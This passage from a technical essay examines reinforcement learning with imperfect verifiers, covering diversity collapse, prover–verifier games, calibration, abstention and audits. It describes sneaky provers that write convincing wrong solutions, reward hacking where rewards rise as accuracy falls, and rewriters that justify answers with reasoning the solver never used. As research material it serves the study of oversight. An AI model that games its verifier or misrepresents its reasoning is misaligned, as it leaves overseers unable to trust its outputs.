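Seven of the most capable models available in 2026 showed very little variety. On the first three difficulty levels they were right 99.1% of the time, but two correct responses differed with a probability of 0.23. The probability was 0.57 for the most varied model with under two billion parameters, which solved 27% of its problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured each of 128 graphs correctly eight times, and 95.1% of the pairs of colourings for the same graph were identical. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because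 the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) stresses that the training objective doesn't favour one correct mode over another. The narrowing comes from how training optimises that objective. In the simplest model, each update changes the prover's internal score for a response by the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose 25% of responses are correct in style A, 15% are correct in style B, and the rest are wrong. With perfect verdicts, the average reward is 0.40, so the score rises by 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 for style A and 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 for style B. Both styles earn full reward, but style A's lead grows until the prover is always right.

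False rejections speed this up. If the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions in style A and 60% in style B, the average reward is 0.33 and the pushes become 0.156 and 0.041, so the difference between them nearly doubles, from 0.06 to 0.115. The earlier table leaves out this feedback, because reweighting by acceptance never changes the shares of two equally accepted styles. In real training, an uneven verifier could therefore have a larger effect than the table shows, or a small initial bias could decide which style dominates.

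Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which should protect less common styles. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) proved in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that such a penalty fails if the difference in reward between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to the penalty's weight. A strategy here is a group of solutions that training tends to strengthen or weaken together.

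For a common form of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the starting odds of two styles by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in their average reward and β is the penalty's weight. Suppose the styles start at even odds and the verifier accepts 95% of style A solutions and 60% of style B solutions. The gap is 0.35, so a weight of 0.1 gives odds of 33 to 1 and leaves style B with 2.9% of the solutions. With acceptance rates of 98% and 90%, style B would keep 31%.

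Huang, Xu and Li also proved that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and solution length, three common training methods concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy. They attribute sudden drops in accuracy late in training to this. In the shorter runs by d'Aliberti and colleagues, variety fell without such a drop, so losing variety doesn't immediately make a prover less accurate.

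### Remedies that rely on the same verdicts

Several methods counter the narrowing by encouraging variety among accepted solutions only. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) spreads the training signal more evenly over them. It measures variety as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that don't appear in the prover's other correct solutions to the problem. That share was 45% higher than with GRPO on AIME problems and 13% higher on MATH, a set of competition problems. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for spreading probability over accepted solutions, because rewarding variety among all solutions mostly encourages new mistakes. On problems that both provers solved, and with equal numbers of correct solutions, the prover trained with this reward used more distinct strategies than one trained without it.

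These methods can't protect a correct solution that the verifier always rejects, because it never counts as valid. They may help when the verifier only sometimes rejects a form. D'Aliberti and colleagues store one accepted example of each mode and rehearse all stored examples equally often. At an acceptance rate of 60%, the verifier accepts at least one of three correct attempts 94% of the time, so style B would soon enter the store and could recover much of its share.

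Rehearsing stored solutions would also make false acceptances more harmful. If the verifier accepted a wrong solution even once, it would be stored, and the prover would then train on it as often as on the correct ones. D'Aliberti and colleagues avoided this problem by using exact checkers. A developer with a learned verifier would need it to be strict about which solutions are stored, and could tolerate some false rejections in return.

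### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions to be somewhat uniform. When they trained a prover only for correct answers, it wrote longer solutions, solved each question in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible, though its answers remained right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. After the prover–verifier game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model.

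Training with the prover-verifier game lowered the prover's accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the prover's accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the prover was limited because one text had to serve both as its working and as an explanation for a weaker reader.

The reward also pushes the prover toward one way of writing even if the verifier rejects no correct solutions, because any solution that doesn't beat its batch's average earns −1. Suppose that late in training all the helpful prover's solutions to a problem are correct, half in style A with a score of 3.0 and half in style B with a score of 2.5. The average is 2.75, so style A earns 0.25 and style B earns −1. A sensible threshold might accept both, yet training suppresses style B. A developer who wants readable solutions may welcome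 this when style B is harder to read, but the reward penalizes style B in the same way when it is merely less familiar to the verifier.

### What the second model changes

In Kim and Lee's decoupled game, one model solves problems and another rewrites the solutions, a division Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested. Kim and Lee first trained the solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, only for correct answers, then kept it fixed. The rewriter, called the translator, is a second copy of the same base model. As the faithful translator it must keep the solver's answer, and as the sneaky translator it argues for a wrong one. The verifier is a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B.

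The faithful translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems, so the pair lost almost no accuracy. But the pair's large lead over a prover from the ordinary game exaggerates the benefit of a second model. Kim and Lee note that that prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may be another major cause of its low accuracy.

The verifier never scores the solver's working, so the solver isn't penalized for an unusual method if the answer is right. The only remaining pressure on it toward uniform solutions is reinforcement learning's general tendency to narrow a model's outputs. But the translator still trains on the verifier's scores, and a faithful rewriting that scores at or below average gets a flat penalty of −2, which pushes the translator toward a familiar form.

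Uniform explanations are a smaller loss than uniform methods if they still support the answer, but an example from Kim and Lee suggests that they may not. The problem asks for the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, it still calculated 126 but then gave 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and answered 126. The correct solution now differed from the incorrect one only in the final number, and it lacked the step that justifies that number.

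This is a single example, and Kim and Lee report that the rewritten solutions generally became shorter and better structured. But the example still shows a gap in the game's definition of faithfulness, which requires only the same final answer. If the verifier scores a method poorly, the translator can justify the answer by a different method, and the reader then checks an argument the solver never used.

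Later verifiers may also see less variety. In Kim and Lee's game, each round's solutions make up twice as much of the verifier's training data as the previous round's, so after eight rounds only about 0.2% of the data comes from the untrained translator. The verifier becomes unfamiliar with forms that the translator dropped early, and may then score them even lower. Kirchner and colleagues gave all earlier rounds equal shares, which should slow this feedback loop.

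### An experiment that could separate the causes

No published study appears to measure how the variety of a prover's correct solutions changes with the strictness of its verifier. Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes gives a key result for each of 16 studies, and none is the variety of correct solutions. Fu and colleagues come closest, because they measure strategies and test verifiers that wrongly reject 5% or 10% of correct solutions. But they introduce those rejections at random and report only their effect on accuracy and success within 32 attempts. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) combines a heavier penalty for false acceptances, which makes the verifier stricter, with a bonus for varied solutions, but tests the two in separate experiments.

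ModeBench would be a good basis for the missing study because its programs identify both correctness and mode exactly. Researchers would train copies of one prover with different rewards, using several random seeds for each reward.

| Reward | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Exact verdicts | Narrowing without any verifier errors |
| Exact verdicts, with 22.5% of correct solutions rejected at random | The effect of receiving fewer rewards |
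| Exact verdicts, with 5% of correct solutions rejected in one form and 40% in another | The effect of uneven false rejections |
| A learned verifier, before and after hardening | The effect of hardening itself |
| Exact verdicts plus a reward for readability | The uniformity that a developer intends |

The comparison between random and uneven rejections is the most important. If the two forms are equally common, the false-rejection rate starts out the same in both cases, so any extra loss of variety with uneven rejections would come from their pattern. Researchers should again compare the verifiers before and after hardening at the same false-acceptance rate.

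When researchers measure variety, they should use the exact program to decide which solutions are correct, rather than the verifier under test. In the two-style example, counting only accepted solutions would lower the measure from 0.50 to 0.47 even if the prover had not changed. Researchers would also need to record features that ModeBench ignores, such as notation, layout and length, because a verifier may reject a form of writing without narrowing the range of modes. Eight responses per problem may be enough, since d'Aliberti and colleagues found that using 32 changed the result by at most 0.01 for the models they trained.

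A further test would show whether the prover can still use a method it has stopped using. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes a prover that never starts a valid approach from one that starts it and fails to finish. Researchers could give the trained prover the opening lines of a solution in the rejected form and check whether it completes the solution correctly. If it does, a developer could probably restore the form with a better verifier or a different prompt; otherwise, the prover would have to learn the method again.

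## Whether calibration and abstention reduce the trade-off

A verifier can reject a correct solution because its threshold is too high given what its scores mean, or because it cannot tell whether the solution is correct. Calibration helps with the first problem by making the scores work as probabilities. Abstention helps with the second by letting the verifier return "undecided" and pass the solution to a check that takes more resources, such as an expert, a set of tests or a stronger model.

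### Putting the threshold in the right place

A verifier is calibrated if, among the solutions it scores as correct with probability p, a share p are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

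Once scores are probabilities, a developer can calculate the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let c_A be the cost of accepting an incorrect solution and c_R the cost of rejecting a correct one. If a solution is correct with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p)c_A on average and rejecting it costs p·c_R. Accepting is at least as cheap when (1 − p)c_A ≤ p·c_R, which rearranges to

p ≥ c_A / (c_A + c_R)

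If the two errors have equal losses, the threshold for accepting a solution is 0.5. If a false acceptance has a loss of 10 and a false rejection has a loss of 2, the threshold is 10/12, or about 0.83.

The rule makes bad decisions when the scores are not calibrated. Suppose 90% of the solutions that a verifier scores at 0.7 are correct. With a threshold of 0.83, the verifier rejects them all, for an average loss of 1.8 per solution, when accepting them would give an average loss of only 1.0. Recalibration fixes this by replacing each score with the fraction of solutions at that score that are correct in a labelled sample.

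Recalibration does not change the ROC curve as long as higher scores still map to higher probabilities, because the solutions stay in the same order. In the three-verifier example, recalibration could help a developer choose between the error rates of A and B, but it could not give A the error rates of C.

Recalibrating separately for each kind of problem, however, can raise the ROC curve for all the problems together, because the verifier then uses information about difficulty that its raw score left out. In an earlier example, correct and incorrect solutions scored 3 and 1 on an easy problem but −1 and −3 on a hard one, so no single threshold could separate them. A developer who knows which problems are hard, and has labelled correct and incorrect solutions to both kinds, can map 3 and −1 to high probabilities and 1 and −3 to low ones.

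### How far to trust the probabilities

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that language models' self-reported confidence was miscalibrated on two large question sets, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, but still useful for choosing which answers to audit. When people checked a sample of answers from each confidence band, they could estimate a model's overall accuracy with little bias.

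*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) is less encouraging. It ranked responses by three measures of confidence, including the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. It then reworded the least confident k% to sound unsure, which should help readers discount wrong answers. If low confidence had tracked errors, a middling k should have worked best, but the best values did not cluster in the middle. The paper concludes that models' confidence often fails to indicate when they are wrong.

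Both of those results concern a model's confidence in its own answers. For verifiers that only accept or reject, calibration means how often each verdict is right, which can differ greatly between the two. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured this for three types of verifier. When a language model judged its own answers to olympiad problems, nearly all its rejections were right, but it rejected only 9% to 13% of the incorrect answers. Public code tests rejected 82% to 91% of incorrect programs.

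Such a self-verifier saves little work, even if the developer uses its verdicts carefully. Suppose it judges 600 correct and 400 incorrect solutions, rejects 44 of the incorrect ones and accepts everything else. The developer can safely act on the rejections, but only 63% of the 956 accepted solutions are correct. That is well short of the 83% that the costs above require, so the developer must either reject the accepted solutions too or send them all to a better check.

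Weighting answers by a weak verifier's verdicts can help even when using those verdicts to discard answers does harm. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the reward came from a majority vote among the prover's own answers. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Weighting the votes by its verdicts beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding answers based on the same verdicts made results worse.

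Calibration depends on both the verifier and the solutions it receives, so a prover can destroy it by changing its solutions. Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.95 to 1,000 solutions, and 950 of them are correct. If the prover finds more ways to write mistakes that earn this score, and the number of incorrect solutions with the score rises from 50 to 190, only 83% of the solutions scored at 0.95 are correct. Accepting them is then no better than rejecting them at the costs above, even though the verifier has not changed.

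Studies that track verdicts during training show declines of this kind. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend. In a run with majority-vote rewards, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. If either reward had been calibrated before training, its probabilities would have been badly wrong by the end, and recalibrating during training requires new labels.

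### A third verdict

Abstention adds a third option to the cost calculation. Let a be the cost of sending a solution to the costlier check, and assume for now that this check is always right. The verifier should accept when accepting costs no more than abstaining, so when (1 − p)c_A ≤ a, or p ≥ 1 − a/c_A. It should reject when p·c_R ≤ a, or p ≤ a/c_R. With c_A = 10, c_R = 2 and a = 0.5, the verifier accepts when p is at least 0.95, rejects when p is at most 0.25, and abstains in between.

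When a solution has a 0.83 probability of being correct, accepting and rejecting it both cost about 1.67 on average, so abstaining is never worthwhile if the follow-up check costs more than this. Errors in that check also narrow the range of probabilities over which the verifier should abstain. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect solutions and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, the range is about 0.42 to 0.94.

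Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, proved that a rule with two thresholds is optimal for any calibrated verifier. They also showed that for the rule to be useful, the verifier must also be sharp, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. Suppose 600 of 1,000 solutions are correct and a verifier scores every one at 0.6. This verifier is perfectly calibrated, but the rule sends all 1,000 solutions to the costlier check, for a total cost of 500. The verifier in the next table is also calibrated and much sharper.

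| Score | Solutions | Of which correct | Verdict without abstention | Verdict with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 500 | 490 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.40 | 250 | 100 | Reject | Undecided |
| 0.04 | 250 | 10 | Reject | Reject |

Abstention reduces the number of correct solutions this verifier rejects from 110 (a false-rejection rate of 18.3%) to 10 (1.7%). The false-acceptance rate stays at 2.5%, and the total penalty falls from 320 to 245.

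Researchers usually plot the share of such a system's decisions that are wrong against its coverage, the share of cases it decides itself. This verifier is wrong on 2.0% of its decisions if it decides only the 500 solutions at 0.98. Adding the 250 at 0.04 raises coverage to 75% and the error share to 2.7%. At full coverage the error share is 12%. The curve combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so it can't show which kind abstention removed. Kiyani and colleagues instead report how often the system uses a costlier check, the share of all incorrect solutions it accepts without that check, and the share of all correct solutions it rejects without it.

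Abstention does not improve the verifier's ROC curve, but it lets a developer use two points on the curve at once. The upper threshold determines the false acceptance rate, and the lower one determines the false rejection rate. In the earlier example, the verifier's scores average 1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. At a single threshold of 0, both error rates are 15.9%. With thresholds at −1 and 1, both fall to 2.3%, but the verifier leaves 48% of solutions undecided. The gain comes from sending those solutions to a more resource-intensive check, which supplies information that the verifier lacks.

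### Abstention under attack

Earlier research on image classifiers examined how abstention (called "rejection" in some papers) works when an attacker alters the pictures. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, count an error on an unaltered picture if the classifier mislabels it or abstains. On altered pictures they don't count abstention as an error, so an attack succeeds only if it produces a wrong label. Their simplest method makes a trained classifier abstain on any picture within a distance γ of the boundary between labels.

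To state the resulting trade-off exactly, let F(d) be the share of pictures that the original classifier mislabels or that lie less than d from its boundary. The error on unaltered pictures is F(γ). If an attacker can move a picture by up to ε, the error under attack is at most F(ε − γ), because a successful attack has to move the picture across the boundary and γ beyond it.

Suppose F(0) is 10%, F(ε/2) is 20% and F(ε) is 40%. With no abstention, the error is 10% on unaltered pictures and up to 40% under attack. Abstaining within ε/2 of the boundary changes these to 20% and at most 20%, and abstaining within ε changes them to 40% and at most 10%. Laidlaw and Feizi trained the classifier and its abstentions together, which lowered both errors compared with this simple method.

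Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, for two classes and any attacker, widening the region where a fixed classifier abstains raises its error on ordinary inputs and lowers its error under attack. The wider region takes in some unaltered examples that the classifier had labelled correctly, which now count as errors. It also takes in some altered examples that the classifier had mislabelled, which no longer count as errors.

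The result depends on counting an abstention on an ordinary input as a full error. Al Makdah and colleagues note that the extra errors are all abstentions, with no increase in wrong labels. So for a verifier, more correct solutions need the more demanding check, but the verifier itself rejects no more of them.

In the earlier bell-curve example, with thresholds at −1 and 1, suppose a sneaky prover raises the average score of its incorrect solutions from −1 to 0. False acceptances rise from 2.3% to 15.9%. Raising the upper threshold to 2 brings them back to 2.3%, and false rejections stay at 2.3% throughout. But the verifier now accepts only 16% of correct solutions outright, down from 50%, and leaves 82% undecided.

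A robustness measure can also be misleading if it never counts abstention on an altered input as an error. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested CCAT, an earlier method, on handwritten digits that an attacker could alter by up to 0.4 per pixel. CCAT abstained on only 1.82% of unaltered digits and reached 75.5% robust accuracy on such a measure. Yet for 99.3% of test digits, it abstained after some change of at most 0.02 per pixel. The equivalent for a verifier would be to accept a correct solution but return "undecided" after someone renames a variable.

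Chen and colleagues therefore penalize abstention according to how much the image was changed. Abstaining on an unaltered image is penalized as heavily as a wrong label, and the penalty falls or stays the same as the change grows. They proved that a classifier that abstains near its boundary can do better than the original when only abstentions on small changes count as errors. It may do worse when nearly all abstentions count, and in the worst case no other classifier can beat their bound. On CIFAR-10, their training method reduced the total loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

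Their penalty depends on a measure of distance, which is hard to define for written solutions, as the earlier comparison of images and text showed. A developer could approximate the penalty by rewording correct solutions without changing the mathematics and counting how many the verifier no longer gives a verdict on.

### When undecided cases pile up

The three-way rule treats the cost of a check as fixed, but reviewer time and computing budgets are limited. In the table above, the verifier sends 250 solutions to the costlier check, 100 of them correct. Suppose reviewers can handle 250, and a sneaky prover adds 500 incorrect solutions that also score around 0.4. Reviewers then reach only a third of the queue. If the developer rejects the rest, about 67 more correct solutions are lost and the false-rejection rate climbs from 1.7% to about 13%. If the developer accepts the rest, about two-thirds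 of the prover's incorrect solutions get through.

Correct but unusual solutions can fill the queue even without an attack. A calibrated verifier whose training data include few solutions of a certain kind should give them middling scores, and it will then abstain on most of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) describes an algorithm called Rejectron, which trains a classifier on labelled examples, then looks for other classifiers that agree with it on that data but disagree with it on new, unlabelled examples. Rejectron abstains wherever it finds such disagreement, because the training data don't determine the answer there. This protects against unfamiliar mistakes, but it would also lead Rejectron to abstain on a correct proof that uses a method missing from the training data.

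For the writer of an unusual solution, a delay is better than a rejection, but an overall limit on false rejections doesn't guarantee that the verifier will delay such solutions instead of rejecting them. The rule of Kiyani and colleagues uses only the verifier's score, and they acknowledge that their guarantees hold only on average over all cases. If 5% of correct solutions use an unusual method, a verifier that rejects all of them and no other correct solutions still meets a 5% limit.

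Abstention also complicates reinforcement learning, because an undecided solution needs a reward if there is no budget to check it. If it gets the same reward as a rejected solution, the prover learns to avoid whatever makes the verifier abstain, including unusual correct methods. If it gets more, a prover that cannot solve a problem gains by writing something hard to judge. Leaving undecided solutions out of the update avoids both incentives, but then any unusual correct solutions among them go unrewarded.

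### Checks on cases the verifier has already decided

A developer also needs more expensive checks on solutions that the verifier confidently accepted or rejected, to detect errors in those verdicts. Kiyani and colleagues include these checks in an algorithm that sets its own thresholds as cases arrive. The developer chooses limits for the two error rates. The algorithm always runs the expensive check on undecided cases and runs it on accepted and rejected ones with a small probability.

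When a check finds an incorrect solution, the algorithm raises the upper threshold by a large step if the solution scored above it and lowers it by a small step otherwise. With a limit of 15%, the steps are in the ratio 85 to 15, so they balance when 15% of incorrect solutions score above the threshold. Correct solutions move the lower threshold in the same way. If the algorithm checks each accepted solution with probability 1 in 20, each error it finds this way counts 20 times, to account for errors in the solutions it didn't check.

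This method requires no calibration, and its guarantee holds even if a prover adapts its solutions to earlier verdicts. But the guarantee is loose for short runs. With 10,000 incorrect solutions, a 10% chance of a random check, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the theorem allows the false-acceptance rate to exceed its limit by about 10 percentage points. In the experiments, both error rates settled close to a limit of 15%. The guarantee also does not limit how many resource-intensive checks an adapting prover can cause.

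In one experiment, a language model filled in Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Costly check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm, limits of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Algorithm, limits of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

The algorithm saved less compute on the hardest maths problems, where the low-compute verifier's scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 high-compute checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks per problem when every answer got a high-compute check.

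### Auditing accepted solutions

Moya and colleagues proved that a verifier's own verdicts cannot guarantee a safe correction, and they designed a correction that uses audits, which are trusted checks of accepted responses. From the audited errors, the method estimates which change to the model's parameters would make accepted errors more common. It removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the remainder during ordinary training. Because Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier makes no false rejections, every accepted response is either correct or an accepted error. If the correction keeps the acceptance rate unchanged, any reduction in accepted errors is therefore matched by an equal increase in correct responses.

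The correction must be stronger than ordinary training's pressure towards errors that the verifier accepts. The audits must also cover the errors the model makes, or at least change the model in a way that reduces unaudited errors too.

On the digit-replacement task described earlier, ordinary training lowered the share of correct responses from 30.5% to 2.2%. When the method audited every accepted response, the share rose to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of accepted responses raised it to 95.2%, with about 72 audits per run instead of 293.

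A simpler correction that skipped the step protecting the acceptance rate finished at 98.4% with full auditing, so that step did not improve the final result. It did speed up learning. After five rounds, correctness was 85.0% with the step and 65.6% without it. Each figure is an average of five runs, but the task is artificial and every audit gave an exact label.

The assumption of no false rejections matters for a hardened verifier. Moya and colleagues show that if the verifier rejects some correct responses, total correctness can fall even as accepted errors fall. This happens when the model loses correct responses that the verifier rejects faster than it gains ones that the verifier accepts.

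Audits of accepted solutions cannot reveal that problem either. Verifier A in the earlier example accepts 672 of 1,000 solutions and rejects 328. Auditing all 672 would find 552 correct and 120 incorrect, whether none, 48 or all of the 328 rejected solutions were correct. The false-rejection rate in those cases would be 0%, 8% or 37% respectively, and only checking rejected solutions can distinguish them.

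### Rechecking rejected solutions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to recheck some of the solutions that a rule-based checker rejected (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). They aim to estimate the false-rejection rate during training and adjust the prover's updates to account for it. *TinyV* instead used a second model to overturn individual rejections.

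One of their two corrections scales differences in reward by 1/J, as the adjustment by El Mansouri and colleagues does. It replaces a verdict r of 1 or 0 with (r − F)/J, where F is the false-acceptance rate. With no false acceptances and a J of 0.8, an accepted solution gets a reward of 1.25 and a rejected one gets 0, so correct solutions average 1, as they would with a perfect verifier. When J is small, the corrected rewards become large and noisy. The second correction reweights the updates and requires only the false-rejection rate, so rechecking rejections is enough.

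Gupta and Joshi report that the second correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker falsely rejected certain formats. With real verifiers, the gain over rule-based rewards was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both corrections assume that every correct solution has the same chance of rejection. The second correction failed on labels that copied the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. No one has tested either correction against false acceptances that a prover can learn to exploit.

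The assumption of equal chances is a particular problem for unusual solutions. In the earlier two-style example, the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions in style A and 60% in style B. The overall false-rejection rate is 22.5%, so J is 0.775 if there are no false acceptances. Dividing rewards by J raises the gap between the two styles' average rewards from 0.35 to 0.45, which strengthens the incentive to use style A. To correct for this, a developer would have to estimate the rate for each style separately, which requires more checks and a way to recognise the styles.

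The estimate also depends on the second verifier's accuracy. Suppose the first verifier rejects 6 of 600 correct solutions and 380 of 400 incorrect ones, and the second accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. If the second verifier rechecked every rejection, it would accept about 5 of the 6 correct solutions and 19 of the 380 incorrect ones. The developer would then estimate the false-rejection rate at about 4%, when the true rate is 1%. This error is easy to correct if the second verifier's error rates are known.

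Errors that two verifiers share are harder to correct, because the second verifier would confirm the first one's mistakes. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, found correlated errors among models with similar false-alarm rates. A developer should therefore choose a second verifier that differs from the first, or have people check part of the sample.

Sample size also limits the estimate. Rechecking 10% of verifier A's 328 rejections would cover about 33 solutions, of which around 5 would be correct. Even with perfect rechecks, the estimated false-rejection rate would typically fall between 5% and 11%, too wide a range to show whether hardening had raised the true rate from 8% to 10%.

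Random checks are needed to estimate how often a verifier is wrong, but checking the cases most likely to need correcting can do more to improve training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers obtained true labels for 20% of the problems to keep majority-vote training from collapsing. The labels prevented collapse when the problems were targeted, but not when they were chosen at random. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to divide it between the two kinds of check.
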